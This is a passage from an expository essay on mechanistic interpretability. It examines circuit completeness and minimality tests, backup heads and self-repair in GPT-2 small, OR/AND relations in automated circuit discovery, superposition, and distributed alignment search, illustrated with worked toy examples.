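A circuit could pass the completeness test by including every head in the model, so Wang and colleagues also tested for minimality. They require each node $v$ in the circuit to make a difference after some other set of nodes has been removed:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

The choice of $K$ is left open to account for redundant parts. A backup head may do nothing in the intact circuit, but it can pass if $K$ contains the heads it backs up.

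Every head in the circuit passed with a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but the scores varied widely. With the other two duplicate token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. With the name movers and negative name movers removed, removing either backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41. (The table of these results implies a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, lower than the 3.10 behind the 87% figure, so it is safer to compare its numbers with each other than with the earlier ones.) The test has no fixed threshold for a "large" score, and 1% is a low one. Passing gives some assurance that no head in the circuit is irrelevant, but an effect of 0.04 in a heavily damaged circuit does little to explain why the intact model answers "Mary".

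None of these tests covers the MLPs, the layer norms or the embeddings. Knocking out the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. The other 11 layers have little effect individually, but knocking them all out lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favours "John". The MLPs are clearly necessary for the task, but the circuit does not explain what they do. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

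### Two toy models that test the criteria

The circuit's results are only as informative as the criteria used to evaluate it. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván constructed two small models for which these criteria give odd results.

In the first, a task has two parts. Node A does one, and either B1 or B2 can do the other. B1 normally inhibits B2, so B2 takes over only when B1 is removed. Each part is worth half a point, so the full model scores 1.

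| Circuit | $F(C)$ | Largest knockout gap | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| A, B2 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| B1, B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no | yes |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no | yes |
| B1 or B2 | 0.5 | 1 | no | no | yes |

Only the full set is complete, so an explanation must include the backup to meet the criterion. Niels and Iván consider this a debatable design decision. The scores also can't be used to tell a backup from a part that is always active. Every number in the table would be the same if B1 didn't inhibit B2 and both ran all the time.

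The minimality test (last column) rules out none of the circuits, not even the full set, although A and B1 do the task equally well with one node fewer. The circuits in the bottom three rows are unfaithful, and the completeness test adds nothing to that result because it is the same as the faithfulness test when $K = \emptyset$. Niels and Iván object to this overlap because a poor completeness score could mean either that a circuit lacks a backup or that it performs badly.

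Their second model adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the whole task, one of the others always outputs −1, and the third always outputs +1. The constants cancel, so the full model scores 1, and so does A alone. But a circuit that contains A and only one of the constants gets the wrong sum and scores 0.

This leads to two strange results. First, the circuit of A and +1 is incomplete, because it scores 0 and the model scores 1. Removing +1 makes it complete, although one would expect an incomplete circuit to need more parts. Second, the full set of three nodes counts as minimal, because removing any one of them ruins the score, even though A alone is just as faithful and complete. The test removes only one node at a time, so it misses the effect of removing the two constants together.

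Niels and Iván's example assumes zero ablation. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, would replace each constant with itself, so ablating either one would change nothing. But the problem would return if the two outputs varied from prompt to prompt and still cancelled. Real circuits come close to this when some heads promote the answer and others suppress it. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a set of 189 heads scored 0.89 on one version of the task, compared with 0.55 for the intact model, because the omitted late heads lowered the score on balance. Wang and colleagues' formula would penalise that circuit by 0.34, the same as a circuit that scored 0.34 below the model.

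Whether a circuit counts as minimal can also depend on how researchers divide the network into nodes. If the two constants form a single node, removing that node changes nothing, so the full circuit is not minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the circuit minimal, although the computation and the unnecessary material stay the same. Niels and Iván conclude that the minimality score should cover every subset of nodes instead of single nodes. For a circuit of 26 heads, that is as impractical as trying every knockout in the completeness test.

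## Must redundant and backup parts be named?

Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires a circuit to include its backups, which Niels and Iván consider a debatable design decision. Whether this requirement is a good one depends on what the spare part was doing when the model produced its output. Two heads may both copy "Mary" to the final position, although one would be enough. Or one head may do the copying while a second contributes little unless the first fails. Ablating one head at a time can miss the spare part in both cases, but the reasons for naming it differ.

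### Parts that are active together

Chen and colleagues classify the ways several components (senders) can jointly affect a later one (the receiver). They call these relations gates, after the parts of a digital circuit. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own amount to the receiver.

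Suppose two senders, $A_1$ and $A_2$, both have the value 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table gives the receiver's value in each run and after an experimenter patches $A_1$ alone, with the values of $A_1$ and $A_2$ in brackets.

| Relation | Normal run (1, 1) | Noising $A_1$ (0, 1) | Corrupted run (0, 0) | Denoising $A_1$ (1, 0) | What detects $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
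| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | noising |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | denoising |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | both |

Noising $A_1$ misses an OR relation because $A_2$ still has its normal value and keeps the receiver on. Denoising $A_1$ misses an AND relation because $A_2$ is still corrupted and keeps the receiver off. The same happens when $A_2$ is patched instead, so noising misses both senders in an OR relation and denoising misses both in an AND relation. Heimersheim and Nanda had already made this point about AND and OR with a hypothetical three-component circuit, and Chen and colleagues added the ADDER case.

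The table assumes that the receiver feeds directly into the output, as Chen and colleagues do. Finding the parts is harder when one relation is nested inside another. In the earlier toy model, the task needs head D and at least one of heads A and B. Noising one head at a time finds only D. Denoising one head at a time finds nothing, because restoring A or B has no effect while D is corrupted, and restoring D alone isn't enough while A and B are both corrupted. Running both tests on every head would therefore still miss A and B.

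### What an automated search keeps

Most automated searches for circuits rely on noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced one called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces an edge's activation with the corrupted one, runs the model and compares the new output with the old one. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the edge for the rest of the search.

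This makes ACDC a greedy search, and it keeps exactly one input to an OR. Removing $A_1$ changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it out. Removing $A_2$ then turns the receiver off, so ACDC keeps it. If the search had tried $A_2$ first, it would have kept $A_1$ instead. Either circuit is faithful, but nothing in it shows that there was an alternative.

Linear estimates miss both senders in an OR gate. To save time, these methods approximate each edge's effect instead of testing it, by multiplying the gradient at the edge by the difference between its normal and corrupted activations. But they estimate each effect with all the other edges at their normal values. Chen and colleagues built an OR gate whose output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x = A_1 + A_2$ and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In the normal run $x$ is 2, where the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and both senders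 get a score of zero. Gradient times input fails as an attribution method for the same reason.

A third group of methods learns a mask over the edges, with a penalty for keeping too many. These methods also keep only one arm, because adding the other would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Which arm they keep depends on the mask's initial values.

Better optimisation wouldn't solve this, because the smallest circuit that meets the criterion is itself missing an edge. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR. The smallest removal-complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND, since cutting one edge is enough to disable an AND. Searching for the smallest circuit therefore leaves out part of the mechanism under either criterion.

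The proof treats one gate at a time. In a circuit with several layers, cutting only the edges into the last component would remove the behaviour, so the smallest removal-complete circuit can be even smaller. In the toy model, head D alone passed the removal test for a similar reason.

### Separating the relations in GPT-2 small

To recover and label both arms, Chen and colleagues use the pattern in the table. They run one search with noising and another with denoising, then compare the results. Edges found only with noising belong to AND relations, those found only with denoising belong to OR relations, and those found with both belong to ADDER relations. The labels are reliable only if the two searches are about equally strict. If noising returns many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will be missing from the denoising result and will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore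 take the same number of edges from each search.

Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task, a task about completing a range of years, and a task about choosing between "herself" and "themselves". Removing the combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for linear estimates, which miss OR relations entirely. The combined circuits also varied less when each search was run with 30 random seeds. For mask-learning circuits of 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, two noising circuits differed on about 90 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did.

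Faithfulness hardly changed, however. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But adding a second OR arm can't improve faithfulness, so this result isn't evidence against including it.

The labels also fit what researchers already knew about the heads. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, senders in an AND relation usually had different roles, while senders in an OR relation nearly always had the same one. For example, several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head in an OR relation. The three name movers instead feed the output in an ADDER relation, so each contributes separately.

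It is not yet clear how common OR relations are in GPT-2 small, because their measured share depends heavily on the method. The greedy search found about as many OR edges as edges of the other two types, but linear estimates and mask learning found far fewer. ADDER relations, which ordinary noising finds, had the largest effect on the output in every task.

### When later parts compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for backups in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different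 prompt.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the right answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The effect appeared even though the model had been trained without dropout.

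Some of this recovery happens because a later part lowers the answer's score less, not because another part takes over. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the score of the top answer, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do, and lower it less when the attention layer that promoted it is ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example in which one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the first component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, which looks like a repair of $0.7x$. At layer 23 of the 32-layer Chinchilla model, almost the entire response was of this kind.

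Rushing and Nanda looked at single heads instead of whole layers, and at ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found that later layers partly compensated for the loss of many heads in several families of models. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

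One cause they did identify is layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its size just before the model computes the logits. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. If $s$ is the divisor before the ablation and $s'$ the divisor after it, and no later head or MLP changes,

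$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 16, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The logit changes by $0.32 - 0.51 = -0.19$, which is a self-repair of about 0.3 even though no other component responded.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributes most, they capped extreme values to obtain it, and elsewhere in the paper they give it as a share of the self-repair instead. The rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of a small model, the divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Measuring a logit difference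 should reduce the problem, because the factor then multiplies a smaller number. For a difference of 4, rescaling by 1.02 adds only 0.08.

Rescaling doesn't explain most of the backup effect in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the divisors at their normal values, the effects of the documented backup heads still grew about 80% as much as usual.

### Is a backup ever dormant?

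Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. The proportional response that they measured in GPT-2 small also appeared in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons carried about half of the effect in each model. The researchers changed those neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

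$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it favours neither answer, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 1.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0.5 in the normal run and 1.5 when the signal is gone. The unit responds to the signal in the same way in both cases, although the increase would make it look like a backup.

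Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the experiments were different. Ahmad and colleagues altered a neuron's signal instead of replacing a whole head's output, and they measured the difference between two sets of logits.

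A unit with a slope is active in the normal run, which is an ordinary reason to mention it in an explanation of that run. However, the evidence on the larger models comes from one task and from units that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. A straight-line response among those units doesn't rule out truly dormant backups elsewhere.

Other evidence suggests that parts of a model counteract each other even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

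### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Whatever the mechanism, a backup's effect should grow when the parts it backs up are gone. Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation. The user supplies a primary set $P$, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $P$ already removed, and computes

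$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid P}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

The vector $\delta_u$ is the change in the model's logits when $u$ is ablated, and $\delta_{u \mid P}$ is the same change with $P$ removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change by its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its normal probability. A head that matters equally with and without $P$ scores zero, however important it is.

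Gong and colleagues prove that the intact model alone may not be enough to identify a backup. They construct a case with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, both with an activation of 1. The primary path has the value $q$, which is 1 normally and 0 when it is removed. The amount of support for the right answer is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

When $q$ is 1, the total is 1 regardless of $b$, so ablating $b$ has no effect and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula. A score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore give $b$ and $n$ the same value. Once $q$ is 0, the total equals $b$, so ablating $b$ removes all the support, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

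The result applies only to perfectly dormant backups and to scores of this type. The backups in GPT-2 small are easier to spot because they attend from the final "to" to "Mary" even without any ablation. Gong and colleagues could distinguish them from other heads with high accuracy from this attention alone. But attention shows only that a head could copy the name, and an experimenter still has to remove the name movers to find out whether the head makes up for their loss.

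They tested the method by checking how well it ranked the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had documented. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their normal effect, scored 0.758, so most of the improvement over that simpler ranking comes from comparing the two conditions. The top of the list was less accurate, with only four of the eight backups among the first eight heads.

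A control experiment shows that the result depends on which heads are removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage caused by removing them, the size of the change in the logits, and their depth in the network. When these sets replaced the name movers as $P$, the score for finding the documented backups averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

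They also tested whether the method makes a circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, measured how much the logit difference fell in each, and took the gap between the two falls as the circuit's incompleteness. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Wang and colleagues' documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. The simpler ranking did better, with a gap of 0.18, but removing the heads it selected changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that the added heads are the right ones.

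This test uses a single knockout, so it doesn't show that the added heads would close the much larger gaps that Wang and colleagues' greedy search found. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero when ranking them, whereas the 2022 study used mean ablation. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by 11% in the newer experiments and 5% in the original ones. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on using zeros, since replacing heads' outputs with their averages over the task's own prompts raised the score from 0.941 to 0.974.

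The method works only if the primary set has already been found. Adding one irrelevant head to the three name movers lowered the score slightly, to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. The results were also weaker for heads other than the name movers. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, the average rank correlation between the score and a separate measure of how much each head repaired was only 0.12, though the two agreed in eleven of the tests.

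### Did the spare part cause the output?

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these cases to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On a simple counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either rock had been missing, the other would still have broken the bottle, so the simple view implies that neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, as is an OR relation with both senders active. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption.

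He expects ordinary ablation to find the preempting part but miss its backup, which has an effect only when the preempting part is gone. But ablation can find the preempting part only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup restored the output completely, ablating the preempting part would change nothing, and ablation would miss both. The self-repair results suggest that most backups are imperfect enough for ablation to find the preempting part.

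In a case of pure preemption, there is a good argument for leaving the backup out. Billy's rock never touched the bottle, so it doesn't help explain why the bottle broke. Similarly, if a head adds nothing to the score of "Mary" in the intact run, it did not help produce "Mary". Including it would make the explanation longer and suggest that the head did something on this prompt.

This argument doesn't work for overdetermination. If heads A and B both copy "Mary", any reason not to name B is an equally good reason not to name A. If an explanation names only A because the search happened to try B first, that choice reflects the search order rather than a difference between the heads. Naming neither would leave the output unexplained, so the explanation should include both heads and the fact that either would have been enough.

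An experimenter who checks only whether the output survives can't tell redundant parts from backups, because a backup that completely replaces a head gives the same results as an OR relation under every combination of knockouts. The experimenter also has to look at what the spare part does in the intact run, or prevent it from responding. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their normal values. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond, so the change in the backups' output accounts for part of the repair.

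Real heads don't fit neatly into either category. In the intact model, the eight backups together contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, compared with 2.52 from the three name movers. When the name movers are removed, the backups' contribution rises to 1.68. They are therefore minor causes of the normal output as well as backups. Rushing and Nanda also report that these heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing removed, so "backup" describes their role on one set of prompts. An explanation that omits them should justify this by their small contribution, which someone can check, rather than by their label. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a clear case of overdetermination in a large language model, where causes usually add up and each has some measurable effect. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small may be cases of overdetermination, but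 their tests can't distinguish it from preemption.

The case for naming a dormant backup is that people use explanations to predict what will happen when they change the model. Someone told only that three name movers produce "Mary" would wrongly expect the model to fail without them. An engineer relying on this explanation to stop the model from repeating names would disable the wrong set of heads. Mueller adds that if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a method that misses redundant parts will consistently miss those kinds of information.

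McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that acts in the intact model or with the parts that would compensate for its loss. I think the answer depends on what is being explained. An explanation of why the model output "Mary" on this prompt should include the parts that acted, even redundant ones and those that worked against the answer, but not a fully dormant backup. An explanation of what the model would do without its name movers must include the backups. A list of parts that are enough to produce "Mary" needs only one arm of each OR.

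If an explanation is meant to predict the effects of interventions, we also have to specify which interventions it covers. Gong and colleagues' eight heads help predict the effect of removing the three name movers. Removing those eight as well might expose further backups, and covering every possible removal would require Chang and Bergen's broad definition, which can include most of the network.

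## What should be named when one piece of information is spread over many neurons?

The heads that copy "Mary" in GPT-2 small are separate components, so an explanation can list them, with or without their backups. A list works less well if no single component holds the information. The signal for which name occurs twice might be a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each of which also belongs to many other patterns. Ablating one neuron would then slightly weaken the signal and disturb several unrelated ones.

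Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described distributed representations in 1986. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported apparent examples in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models in 2022 that suggested superposition as a reason. Much of the field then turned from neurons to learned features, which are directions in one network's activations found by training a second network. By late 2026 several researchers, including Cammarata, were arguing that this shift had been a mistake.

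### Two features on two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries two features. Feature $f$, which might be "the second name occurs twice", lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An unrelated feature $g$ lies along (0.8, −0.6). When $f = 10$ and $g = 5$, the neurons' activations are

$$10\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 5\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (10,\ 5).$$

A later component can recover $f$ by weighting the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding them, which gives $6 + 4 = 10$. The directions are at right angles, so $g$ doesn't affect the result.

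| Intervention | Neurons | Reading of $f$ | Reading of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (10, 5) | 10 | 5 |
| zero the first neuron | (0, 5) | 4 | −3 |
| zero the second neuron | (10, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| remove the direction of $f$ | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

Ablating the neurons one at a time shows that both matter to $f$, but this explains little because both also matter to $g$ and to nearly any other feature this layer could carry. One neuron's activation doesn't determine the value of $f$, since the first neuron is also at 10 when $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 12.5. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is enough to work out how strongly $f$ is present and how to change it without changing $g$.

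A direction across the neurons of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small is a single item, but writing it down takes 3,072 numbers, one per neuron, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's warning about counting entities applies. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is part of the mechanism because a later component weights the activations that way. The explanation should name that component along with the direction, since anyone can pick an arbitrary direction and give it a name.

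### Three features on two neurons

In superposition, two neurons can represent three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A reading along one feature's direction gives that feature's value plus −0.5 times the value of each of the other two.

| Active features | Neurons | Readings of the three features |
|---|---|---|
| first at 10 | (10, 0) | 10, −5, −5 |
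| first at 10, second at 6 | (7, 5.2) | 7, 1, −8 |
| all three at 10 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If the next step is a ReLU, it removes the negative readings and fully corrects the first row. It can't correct the second row, where the readings are 7 and 1 instead of 10 and 6, or the third, where the features cancel out and seem absent. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

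Interference like this adds to what a complete explanation must include. In the second row, the first feature's reading is 7 because the second feature lowered it by 3. If the network gave a wrong answer as a result, the explanation would have to include a feature that has nothing to do with the question. Interference also means that ablating one feature can change the reading of another. If only the second feature is active, at 10, removing the first feature's direction lowers the second feature's reading to 7.5, even though the first feature isn't present.

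The explanation should also include the nonlinear step. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. If the features are rare enough, a reading with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both, but the best linear reading misses at least half. In wider layers the gap is also large. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width has to grow almost with the square of the number of active features. Methods that exploit sparsity can do this with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. An explanation that names directions but assumes a linear reading may therefore underestimate what the layer holds.

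### Any six of ten neurons

Spreading information out also multiplies the minimal sufficient sets. Suppose ten neurons each output 1 when the second name occurs twice, and a later component responds if their sum is at least 6. Any six of them are enough, and none of the six is superfluous, so the number of minimal sufficient sets is

$$\binom{10}{6} = 210.$$

Each neuron is in 126 of these sets, and no neuron is in all of them. Removing any one neuron changes nothing, so someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the ten mattered.

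A set of six passes the removal test as well, because the four neurons left over can't reach the threshold, but it fails knockout completeness. If the experimenter knocks out one of the six in both the circuit and the model, the circuit has five neurons left and fails, while the model has nine and succeeds. Even a set of nine fails if the experimenter knocks out four of them, since the circuit is down to five and the model still has six. Only the full set of ten passes. But a list of all ten omits the most useful fact, that six are enough. The short description "the sum of these ten neurons, with a threshold of 6" correctly predicts the result of all 1,024 possible knockouts.

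Real neurons come close to this in some cases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he chose 12 neurons and tried all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

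Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and replacing random neurons never did. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model and eight in another. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but only 4 of the 13 where it was strong, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so the pattern resembles the ten-neuron example with unequal weights, and many different subsets can change the model's answer when it is already close to switching.

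These subsets are minimal only among the 12 neurons chosen, and they are sufficient to change an answer but not necessarily to produce it. Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can matter without carrying the relevant information. He chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on. To show that neurons carry a piece of information, an experimenter has to swap in their values from an input where that information is different.

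### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for information that may be spread over many neurons. Its method, distributed alignment search, starts with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm and looks for the part of the activations that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. For the Mary and John sentence, it could work as follows.

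1. Write down an algorithm with a named variable. Let $V$ be the position of the name that occurs twice, first or second. The algorithm outputs the name in the other position.
2. Choose a place where the network might hold $V$, such as the residual stream at the final "to" after layer 8.
3. Take a base prompt and a source prompt with different values of $V$. The base is the usual sentence, where John gives the drink, and the source is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". If $V$ has its value from the source, the algorithm's output on the base changes from "Mary" to "John".
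4. Run the network on both prompts, rotate the two activation vectors, and replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source. Then rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, leaving the network's own weights alone, until the network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible.

Step 4 produces the new activation vector

$$h' = R^\top\big(P R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big),$$

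where $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates. The result is the interchange accuracy, which is the share of new prompt pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If they match on 180 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 0.9.

The two-neuron example shows why the rotation is necessary. The base has $f = 10$ and $g = 5$, with activations (10, 5), and the source has $f = 2$ and $g = 9$, with activations (8.4, −3.8). Copying the first neuron's activation from the source into the base gives (8.4, 5). This makes $f$ 9.04 and $g$ 3.72, so neither feature has its value from either prompt. Rotating the axes to lie along the two features first makes it possible to set $f$ to 2 by copying one coordinate, while $g$ stays at 5. The neurons' activations are then (5.2, −1.4), which match neither run, although both features have their intended values.

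Geiger and colleagues found structure in small networks that earlier methods had missed by assuming that each variable had its own neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of their method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of deciding whether a price lay between two limits. Alpaca's activations aligned well with an algorithm that uses two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

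An explanation of this kind names an algorithm, a place and a subspace. It doesn't describe which components wrote the information there or how later ones use it, so path patching or a similar method is still needed to find those connections. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the subspace is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found tiny networks in which one algorithm aligned perfectly with several subspaces.

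### When a swap works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, object that a swap can succeed by waking up a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Consider a network with three hidden neurons that should output its input $x$. The first neuron holds $x$, but nothing later uses it. The second is always 0, though the output would respond to it. The third also holds $x$ and does the real work:

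$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. A perfect swap should also give 5, but here the third neuron hasn't changed. The first neuron's activation differs between the two runs, and the swap carried that difference into the dormant second neuron.

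Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in the indirect object task and in factual recall. They don't reject the method, and for the indirect object task they show a subspace that is not an illusion, located where one would expect it from the known circuit. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later components ignore. In the example this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap does nothing. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that reasonable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues saw in practice came from how they trained and evaluated the swaps. Even if they are right, the value 2 on the second neuron never occurs in a normal run, and an experimenter can look for such values under any definition of an illusion.

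The second objection is that a flexible enough search can find an algorithm the network doesn't use. Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, which is a linear operation, but the general theory behind it also allows nonlinear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect object task. These models couldn't do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the maps.

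Researchers can guard against overly flexible maps by allowing only linear ones, and by running the same search on a random network as a control, as Chang and Bergen did for their subnetworks. A map that scores well on the random network is too flexible to be evidence about the trained model. Researchers can also test the map on names that were not used in the search, because a map that has memorised particular names should not be expected to work on new ones. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and an explanation that depends on this assumption should state it.

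### Circles and curves

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. If Sunday is at angle 0 and each day adds a seventh of a turn, then "two days later" is a rotation by about 103 degrees. The axis through Sunday can't distinguish Monday from Saturday, because both have the value 0.62 on it. When Engels and colleagues altered the circle in two larger models, their answers to questions such as "two days from Monday is" changed in ways that showed the models used the circle.

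A circle still lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace, so distributed alignment search can swap it with $k = 2$. The explanation has to name both the plane and the arrangement of the days in it. Seven directions labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would describe the same activations but leave out the order that the arithmetic depends on.

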